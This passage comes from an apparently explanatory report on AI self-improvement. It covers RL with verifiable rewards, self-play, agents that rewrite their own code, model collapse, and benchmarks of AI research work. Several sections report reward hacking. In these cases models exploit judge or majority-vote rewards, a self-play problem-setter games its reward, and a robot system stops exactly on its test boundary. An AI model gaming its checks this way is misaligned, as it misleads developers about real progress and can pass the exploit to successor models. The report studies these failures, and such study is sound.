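The gains are small, at one or two points for a week of training. Liu and colleagues tested only two group sizes, 16 and 512 rollouts per problem, and the runs also differed in how many problems each step covered. The efficiency gain was larger, with about three times as many useful rollouts per second at 512 as at 16. In the larger groups, 62% of rollouts came from groups with both successes and failures, compared with 41% in the smaller ones. The chips also produced rollouts twice as fast, because large batches kept them busier.

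### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published the fullest account of a large RLVR run. The company started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

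The resulting model, R1-Zero, averaged 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, up from 15.6% at the start of training. Its responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although DeepSeek had not taught it to check its own work.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain much of this. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics contest held after the base model's training data ended, while the ordinary chat model built on the same base scored 43.2%.

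Training R1-Zero was also cheap. Assuming $2 per GPU-hour, *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost at $202,000, or about four cents per rollout. This excludes pretraining and the earlier experiments on a smaller model.

### Curves with a ceiling

DeepSeek's run used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining the base model, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, so there was plenty of room to do more. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out what more training buys. The pass rate on unseen problems followed an S-shaped curve:

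pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It reaches 45% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 20,000, 54% after 40,000 and just under 57% after 80,000. Each doubling takes twice as many additional GPU-hours as the previous one and adds fewer percentage points.

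Khatri and colleagues fitted one of these curves to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also found that many popular refinements only help a model reach its performance ceiling faster, while larger batches, longer rollouts and a bigger model raised the ceiling. One bigger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

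In an early version of the method, doing the final layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, though the change mattered much less for the same model once the other improvements were in place. An AI system might find a fix like this, and it would help every later run. More rollouts alone can't keep the loop going if the model and the problems stay the same, but the research route can raise the ceiling that limits the data route.

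How widely these curves apply is uncertain. The unseen problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of such forecasts depended on the mix of training problems and the subject tested. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that no single straight line on a logarithmic scale described all of training in the game environment Craftax, and argued against expecting scaling laws for every reinforcement learning task.

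### How much one rollout can teach

A pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit of information per rollout. It usually supplies less, because a result that was almost certain beforehand is not very informative. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Checking whether an answer is correct provides an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of a correct answer, p, is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. The 5.3 million correctness checks in R1-Zero's training therefore provided at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 0.7 megabytes.

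Pretraining supplies far more information than reinforcement learning with checkable answers, because every token separately tests the model's prediction. If each token carried just one bit that the model could not already predict, 10,000 tokens of text would supply 10,000 bits. A rollout of the same length supplies at most one bit, and the developer also has to pay to generate it.

A bit of reward can be more useful than a bit of ordinary text, because the reward concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve, while much of the information in text concerns wording and incidental facts. Even so, 0.7 megabytes of verdicts seems too little to teach a model much mathematics from scratch, which fits the view that the base model already had most of what it needed.

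### New ability or more reliable ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for that view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions hundreds of attempts at each problem and compared pass@k, the share of problems with at least one success in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

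Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. In a two-problem example, the model initially solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B, because training has made it favour the approach that works on A. Its average score on one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

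Lucky guesses could distort this comparison, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had found at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, whereas distillation from a stronger model can teach it new ones.

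*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by retesting the untrained version of a small model on 29 school mathematics problems that the model had failed before training and solved afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. The problems were easy, though, and the untrained model solved them on 23.5% of single attempts.

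Researchers on the other side of the dispute say that such experiments stop too early or use the wrong problems. ProRL trained for thousands of steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies that the base model had not shown. Liu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, argue that the apparent limits of RLVR sometimes result from too few rollouts.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both patterns in the same experiments. They trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, success on one attempt rose while success within 1,024 attempts fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved, training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Coverage tended to rise more where the base model had solved few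 problems.

They also compared the methods that the Qwen model used before and after training, taking 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24 before training. However, 12.7% of its responses used a method absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 responses, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used a faster binary search. This is limited evidence of new ability, because the base model might use the missing methods if it gave 1,000 responses instead of 16.

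The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "never" means "not within the number of attempts the developer can afford". Cheaper inference therefore brings harder problems within reach, but only slowly, since a problem with a success rate of one in a million needs 10,000 times as many attempts as one with a rate of one in 100.

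Greater reliability already helps the feedback loop, because each correct solution then takes less compute. The loss of rare solutions is more worrying, because the next round of training would have to build on them. In the example above, the model can no longer solve problem B, and running the same process again won't restore that ability.

As a remedy, Cai and colleagues took problems that a model solved only after dozens of attempts, or not at all in 256, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them. They then ran ordinary RLVR and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, this raised success within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5 points. A few outside examples can therefore help considerably, but someone has to supply them, and the most advanced model has no stronger model to learn from.

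### Carrying over to work that is hard to check

Training on checkable problems could still speed up the parts of AI research that can't be checked quickly, such as choosing which questions to ask, if the skills carried over to them.

DeepSeek's results suggest that they carry over only partly. R1, which DeepSeek released for general use, went through more training stages than R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the project, gives scores at each stage. The table shows the effects of two reinforcement learning stages, an earlier one that used reasoning problems and a final one that added rewards for helpfulness. Supervised training came between them.

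| Test | Reasoning stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,534 → 1,687 | 1,746 → 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

The reasoning stage greatly improved mathematics scores but had little effect on scores in the two tests of general usefulness, and one of those scores fell. They rose sharply only when DeepSeek rewarded helpfulness directly. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because another AI model judges the responses in both tests. DeepSeek had collected the judgements for its helpfulness reward using the prompt format of one of the tests, Arena-Hard.

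Skills did not carry over consistently in the experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues either. The Qwen and Gemma models trained on the same mathematics problems, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its performance in general. So a developer can't assume that a model with a better mathematics score will also do better on other tasks.

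Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models on three measures dominated by mathematics and programming. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. WeirdML is scored automatically, so the lack of a verifier can't explain the result. A likelier explanation is that developers had not trained models for tasks of that kind. If so, RLVR may help with only some tasks that have checkable answers.

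### Satisfying the check without doing the task

A model trained with RLVR can learn to pass the check without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it used a second model to score helpfulness. The reward kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, and did not use model-based scores for reasoning problems.

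Simple rules for checking answers can also reward lucky guesses. DeepSeek's training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. If a model guesses blindly on a question with four options, a group of 16 rollouts contains four correct answers on average and at least one 99% of the time. The algorithm then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the correct guesses. This effect should average out over many questions, but it adds noise, and the grading rewards any trick that makes guessing more accurate.

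Numerical answers to mathematics problems are harder to guess, but checking them still doesn't test the reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the trained model's solutions to six of the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly, and found a valid argument for only four.

A rising reward can also reflect better formatting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early gain came from the model learning to put its answers in the required format. A further 2,000 steps did improve its reasoning, raising accuracy under lenient grading from 30.0% to 40.8%. The strict score alone would have greatly overstated the model's improvement in mathematics.

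These failures matter more in a feedback loop than in a single training run. If a model learns to exploit a check and then writes training data or tests for its successor, the successor may learn the same exploit. The developer may not notice, because the same check also measures progress.

### Where new problems come from

In RLVR, once a model solves a problem nearly every time, most groups of attempts at it contain only successes and provide no training signal. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem with a pass rate of 90% or more, because problems that had become too easy usually stayed that way. Dropping them raised the model's performance ceiling. Stronger models therefore need harder problems, and people have written a limited number of these with reliable answers.

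DeepSeek used about 80,000 reasoning problems for R1, many of them from exams and contests. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check, though software can check proofs written in a formal language. Programs can generate logic puzzles in almost unlimited numbers, but practice on puzzles may not help much with research.

AI can also help build the verifiers. DeepSeek had collected more than 7,600 programming contest problems without their official tests, so it asked an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generate tests. It then discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that caught known incorrect solutions. This is a small working example of the data route, but it relied on solutions that people had already written and graded.

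Checking answers also takes time. Guo and colleagues explain that slow tests had kept DeepSeek from using much reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for the ordinary chat model, whereas its AIME score was twice the chat model's. If each check took ten minutes, checking as many rollouts as R1-Zero used in training would take almost 900,000 machine-hours.

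AI research is a harder case because checking an answer often requires an experiment. If testing each idea took a training run of 100 GPU-hours, 5.3 million rollouts would need 530 million GPU-hours for experiments, more than 5,000 times what R1-Zero's whole training run used. Developers could use fewer rollouts, which would give the model far less practice, or test ideas in much smaller runs, whose results might not hold at full scale.

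## Experiments in which a model's output trains its successor

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers can improve a model, but a feedback loop also requires each improved model to help produce the next improvement. Researchers have run many experiments with several such rounds. Most produced gains, but the gains usually shrank after the first few rounds.

### From long searches to quick answers

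Each round of iterated distillation and amplification uses extra inference to find better answers, keeps those that pass a check, and trains the model to give them directly. The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were good and who would win. In each round, copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Before every move, a search program used the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which made the play much stronger but took much more compute. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had selected and the eventual winner, so the next round's search started from better estimates.

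According to Ord's essay for Forethought, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. With search, its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

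Even in this success, the network never learned most of the benefit of search. It still played 2,130 Elo points better with search than without it, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. The process ended because the network could no longer get better at predicting the search, although search still greatly improved its play.

Go also has exact rules, so a program can work out the result of any sequence of moves without error. Every game has a definite winner, so the training signal is never wrong. Language tasks often lack both exact rules and a definite outcome. No program can work out how a reader will respond to an essay or what an untried experiment will find, and people may disagree about which of two research plans is better.

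### Ord's two outcomes

Ord suggested that developers could revive the growth of pretraining by running a reasoning model for a long time to write proofs and programs, then adding the good ones to the next model's pretraining data. For writing that no program can check, the model could draft many essays, edit them several times and keep only the best. This would relieve a shortage of high-quality text.

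Repeating the cycle of amplification and distillation many times might instead lead to recursive self-improvement. Ord thought each cycle might be much shorter than the gap between major pretraining runs, but he warned that progress might level off early, or that each new model might need many more parameters to learn what the last one had worked out. The steps might also be too slow or too numerous, and the engineering might take years.

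Later experiments have mostly tested whether progress levels off early. DeepSeek trained its small distilled models in a single round on solutions from R1, a stronger model, so their results can't show whether it does.

### A model that sets its own problems

AlphaGo Zero always had a well-matched opponent, because it played against itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to give a language model something similar by having it write its own programming problems. Each problem has a program, an input and an output, such as a program that doubles a number, the input 3 and the output 6. The model sees part of the problem and has to work out the rest, and a computer runs the program to check the answer.

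The model earns a reward for setting good problems as well as for solving them. A problem earns nothing if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the model's success rate, so a problem it solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves half the time earns 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards setting problems it can only just solve.

The method raised the average scores of programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The skills also carried over to mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter programming model gained 15.2 points without training on any mathematics problems. The method eases the shortage of new problems, at least for problems whose answers a computer can run.

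The loop would accelerate only if better models gained more from teaching themselves. The larger models did gain more, but they were separate models, not successive rounds of one model, and larger models take more compute to train. Progress can also stall in long runs. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes research that traced a plateau in self-play to the problem-setter, which had learned to exploit its reward.

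### Agents that rewrite their own code

A cheaper approach than retraining a model in every round is to leave its weights alone and have an agent rewrite the code around it, including its instructions, tools and memory. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent and ran 80 rounds, each producing one new agent. The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The system kept an archive of old agents, so later rounds could build on any of them. It did worse without the archive, or when the original agent made all the edits.

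This design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself. The assumption fails for an agent that, say, writes poetry. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let an agent edit both the code that does its task and the code that makes the improvements. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. After 100 rounds, the median score had risen from 0 to 0.71, but it stayed at 0 when the agent could not edit the code that makes the improvements. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format.

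*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to the feedback loop. A system called AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of an AI research agent over eight days, tested the candidates on the same budget and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks.

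The search showed no sign of accelerating, though. The successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not become easier to find. The better research agents could not have sped up the search during this run, because the engineers' agent proposed all the rewrites.

### Lost variety and copied errors

Training on a model's own output can also make its successor worse. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known warning of this in 2024. According to the summary of this research in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, repeated training on self-generated data can make the range of a model's output collapse. Suppose a phrase appears in one sentence out of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a successor trained only on that sample would then have no example to learn from. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) likens the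 process to language passing from one generation of learners to the next, with self-training amplifying the biases a model already has.

Fresh data can prevent collapse by bringing back rare cases. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) analyses a simplified language model that learns in each round from a mixture of true data and its own output. The model may keep improving, settle near or above its starting level, or collapse.

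Filtering removes wrong answers before they reach the successor, but it can't restore solutions that the model no longer produces, and it may keep too many easy ones. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a small model on medical exam questions for five rounds. With two older methods that train a model on its own correct answers, accuracy rose and then fell, possibly because the model overfitted to easy examples. A new method that collected more hard examples kept improving the model, but the gains shrank. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite mathematical proofs, got most of its gains in the first two or three rounds. Performance then levelled off or fell, apparently because the model had already learned the most useful kinds of rewriting.

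Results can be less stable when a model edits its own weights. In *Self-WSP* (2026), three such models went through eight further rounds on a mathematics benchmark. One gained three points, one finished with its starting score, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

Filtering a model's outputs works only as well as the check used to select them. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that rewarded themselves for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Their answers and rewards improved at first, but prolonged training led to reward hacking and sudden collapse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites a case in which models learned to ignore the question and give a fixed reply, which a majority vote can't detect because all the attempts agree.

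*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) collects more examples. In one self-play experiment, the share of answers that the model's own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy on a hidden test stayed at 20%. In another study, a robot system accepted a series of changes that all passed its tests, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary the test used to decide whether it had reached its target.

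### Whether later rounds improve faster

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better agents while its method of improvement stays the same. Under the stricter criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

The cleanest test of whether a system has produced a better improver is to give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare the results. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four had run this test. Three found that the later improver did better, and the fourth had mixed results.

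*Hyperagents* came close: improvers developed on other tasks were much better than the original improver at producing agents to grade olympiad mathematics. Chen and colleagues did not count this test because the old task agents had moved to the new task along with the improvers. The November 2026 version of the paper attributes nearly all of the benefit to the improvers but states that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

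Other comparisons suggest that a better improver adds only a little. In *SelfSearch* (2026), which evolves coding agents, having the original agent make all the edits lowered the average success rate by 1.7 points with one underlying model and 2.9 with another. Srikanth and colleagues compared one of their improved agents with the engineers' agent at proposing rewrites, in three runs each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent approached its final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to tell whether its search was faster.

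The most informative experiment is in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The system improved an open 35-billion-parameter model by generating training data, editing the code around the model and adjusting its weights. The model did all the proposing and judging, apart from automatic checks of its answers. Each of the five rounds had the same budget. After the first round, the researchers compared keeping the original improver with letting the system revise it between rounds. The table gives the average gains in percentage points across four benchmarks.

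| Improver | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 and 4 together | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original throughout | 10.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| Revised between rounds | 10.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 26.2 |

Both improvers started round 2 from the same system, so the 2.3-point difference is good evidence that the revised one was better. But the original improver's gain had fallen by 6 points since round 1, because the easiest improvements were gone. The revision made up for a little over a third of that loss, whereas a self-accelerating loop would have required it to make up for more than the full 6 points. The comparison also leaves out the separate budget used for the revisions.

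The first round removed about 18% of the remaining failures and the fifth only about 4%. The maximum score of 100% therefore doesn't explain the smaller gains in later rounds, though it could make gains in points look small even if the improver was getting better. Tan and colleagues also ran three rounds on six leading models without changing their weights. The average gains were 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points, or about 37%, 22% and 12% of the remaining failures.

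None of these experiments shows a later round improving a system faster than an earlier one at equal compute. The evidence supports the weaker claim that AI can sometimes improve the process that improves it, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvement.

These experiments leave open what would happen at an AI company. The loops mostly reused the same underlying model and a limited set of tasks, and Tan and colleagues argue that without new information from outside, such a loop can only make better use of what the model already contains. A company can pretrain a new model, collect new problems and run new experiments between rounds. This might keep the gains from shrinking, but would also make it harder to tell how much of the progress came from the loop.

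## Experiments on AI systems and AI-assisted people doing research work

A self-improvement feedback loop requires AI to find better ways of training the next model, either alone or by helping people. Testing the next model can show whether it does, but METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) points out that this is a lagging measure, because the benefit appears only after training. Several groups have therefore tested the research work itself, some by giving AI systems a task to do alone and others by comparing people working with and without AI tools.

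### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent, also called AlphaEvolve, that runs on Google's Gemini models and has already shortened the training of models in that family. People give it a program and an automatic way to score new versions. A fast Gemini model proposes a wide range of changes, and a more powerful one adds deeper suggestions. The system runs and scores every new version, then makes further changes to the most promising ones.

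One target was a kernel (a low-level program that does one kind of calculation on the chips) that multiplies large matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into smaller problems, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The overall saving was much smaller because the kernel took up only a small part of training time. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a total saving of 1% implies that the kernel's share was about 5%. Eliminating its running time entirely would have saved only that 5%. The team also chose this target carefully. The DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov explained in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that the team looks for critical parts where a speed-up will have the most effect.

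A single 1% saving adds almost nothing to the loop. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, Google would need to find about 110 such savings every year to account for all of that growth. The saving in labour may matter more. Optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks, whereas AlphaEvolve needed days of automated experiments, so the same engineers could optimise far more of the training code.

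AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had become a regular tool for chip design. In two days it had found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of fast memory, while similar work had taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Klarna's much larger gain may mostly reflect how much room its code left for improvement.

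Announcements like these leave out failed attempts. Google DeepMind gave a success rate only for mathematics. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it 20% of the time.

### Tests with a fixed goal

Speed-ups are much larger when the starting code has more room for improvement. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on the starting code and don't predict the speed-up of a real training run. The comparison between models is more informative, and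 it shows that Claude models are rapidly getting better at reaching a goal that someone else has set.

METR found a similar pattern over a longer period. In an early round of tests with models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gave agents and human experts the same AI research problems. Every agent beat the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were ahead, and they kept improving with more time. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most were no better than the reference solution METR supplied.

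By November 2026, the experts had lost most of that advantage, at least on problems with a clear score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

They also updated METR's time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed harder tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy for the models. It could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

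### What a 27-hour horizon leaves out

The task times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are for people with little or no knowledge of the project, such as new hires or contractors. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "27-hour" task much sooner, so a laboratory can't hand AI every job that takes its own staff 27 hours. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found that time horizons in other fields are growing similarly but are at different levels, and it expects them to differ by several powers of ten across all economically valuable work.

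A 50% success rate is enough for some kinds of research and far too low for others. Suppose a project has five steps that must all succeed, each as long as the model's 50% time horizon. With one attempt per step, the model completes the project about 3% of the time. If the developer runs five independent attempts per step and a verifier can pick out the successful ones, the figure rises to about 85%. Without a verifier, somebody has to read and judge all 25 attempts, which may take longer than doing some of the steps by hand.

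METR's November tests included work that calls for this kind of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

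The failure to design useful evaluations is more relevant to the loop than the philosophy result. Developers need evaluations to tell whether a new training method has worked, and they need verifiers for reinforcement learning. An AI system that can't write good tests still depends on people to decide what counts as an improvement, even if it can optimise against any test it is given.

### Who supplies the ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun

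A system can improve a program with known techniques or with new ones. The difference matters because known techniques eventually run out. The NanoGPT speedrun offers an unusually complete record of both. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set pretraining loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 successive records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, about a 31-fold speed-up. In April, METR (2026) classified every record by where its main idea came from:

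| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | FlashAttention 3, a library that speeds up part of a transformer | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work | Skip connections in the pattern of U-Net, an older network design | 3.0-fold |
| Invented during the contest | Muon, a new method for adjusting the weights | 1.6-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, invented ideas produced only about a seventh of the gain. This understates their value, because developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted one of them, Muon. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records relied on an invented idea. Early contributors could borrow from published research, but their successors had less left to borrow. An AI system that could only import ideas would probably also progress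 quickly at first and much more slowly afterwards.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent rewrote a kernel, and another found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which no human contributor had noticed. METR judged all four contributions to be shallow or moderately deep, and none used a newly invented idea.

This is limited evidence. If a third of the later records were inventions, four chosen at random would include none about a fifth of the time. METR also thought the AI contributions looked much like recent human ones. Nobody has disclosed how much guidance the agents had, how much compute they used or how many attempts failed first.

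The AI company Prime Intellect has published more of that missing information. It had agents work on a version of the speedrun and released the logs of about 10,000 runs and the agents' working notes. The agents beat the human record. Prime Intellect found them very good at searching through settings and combining existing methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. They also had trouble working without supervision. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

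Those logs are better evidence that the agents were short of new ideas than the four official records are, though the cause is less certain. Prime Intellect later suggested that the agents might have focused too much on other people's submissions. If so, changing their instructions or what they could read might have helped, even with the same model.

METR has also used the speedrun to try out its "expenditure horizon", which measures how cost-effective agents are at optimisation compared with people. It has to put human labour, experiment compute and the cost of running the AI on one scale. The early results were underwhelming, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, though the newest models might do better.

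Even a new idea that wins the speedrun may not help much with a leading model. The contest uses a network with 124 million parameters, and small-scale tricks often stop working in large runs. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods developed this way would be used in real training. Contamination can also make a known technique look like a discovery, because the model may have read about it during pretraining. Starting the agent from the latest record prevents it from copying later entries, but the agent can still draw on ideas from the wider literature.

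### An open-ended project

Anthropic gave Claude more freedom in an experiment published in April 2026. A group of agents had to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other.

The score measured how much of the performance gap a method recovered between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. If those two scored 60% and 80%, for instance, a method that brought the strong model to 70% under weak supervision would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

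The agents worked about ten times as many hours as the two researchers, who put in around 80 hours between them over a week. Nobody knows how far the researchers would have got in ten weeks. For a company deciding how to do research, though, the result it can buy matters more than the hours worked. The agents cost about $22 an hour, and many of them can work at once, whereas hiring more researchers takes months.

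The more serious limitation is that the method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models, even though the agents had nearly closed the gap on the test. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which made the task unusually suitable for agents because they could try many ideas and immediately see which ones raised the score. In much of AI research, someone would first have to devise such a score.

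### Choosing the next step

In ordinary research, researchers also have to decide what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude on this in the replay experiment described earlier. Claude's suggestions beat the human researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. What these figures mean depends heavily on how Anthropic chose the decisions.

Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

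So the people in this comparison had already made choices that turned out badly. Anthropic ran the same test on another 127 moments when the person's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose the judge prefers Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time when the person's step is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong. The judge would then prefer the model's suggestions more than half the time overall only if more than about 68% of the person's steps were weak. Nobody has measured that share, but it seems unlikely to be so high among skilled researchers.

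The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the human choices stayed the same while the models changed. But with only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The judge is also from the same family as the models, so it may be biased toward their reasoning. The second set of moments partly checks for this bias, since the judge's verdicts there did not always favour the models.

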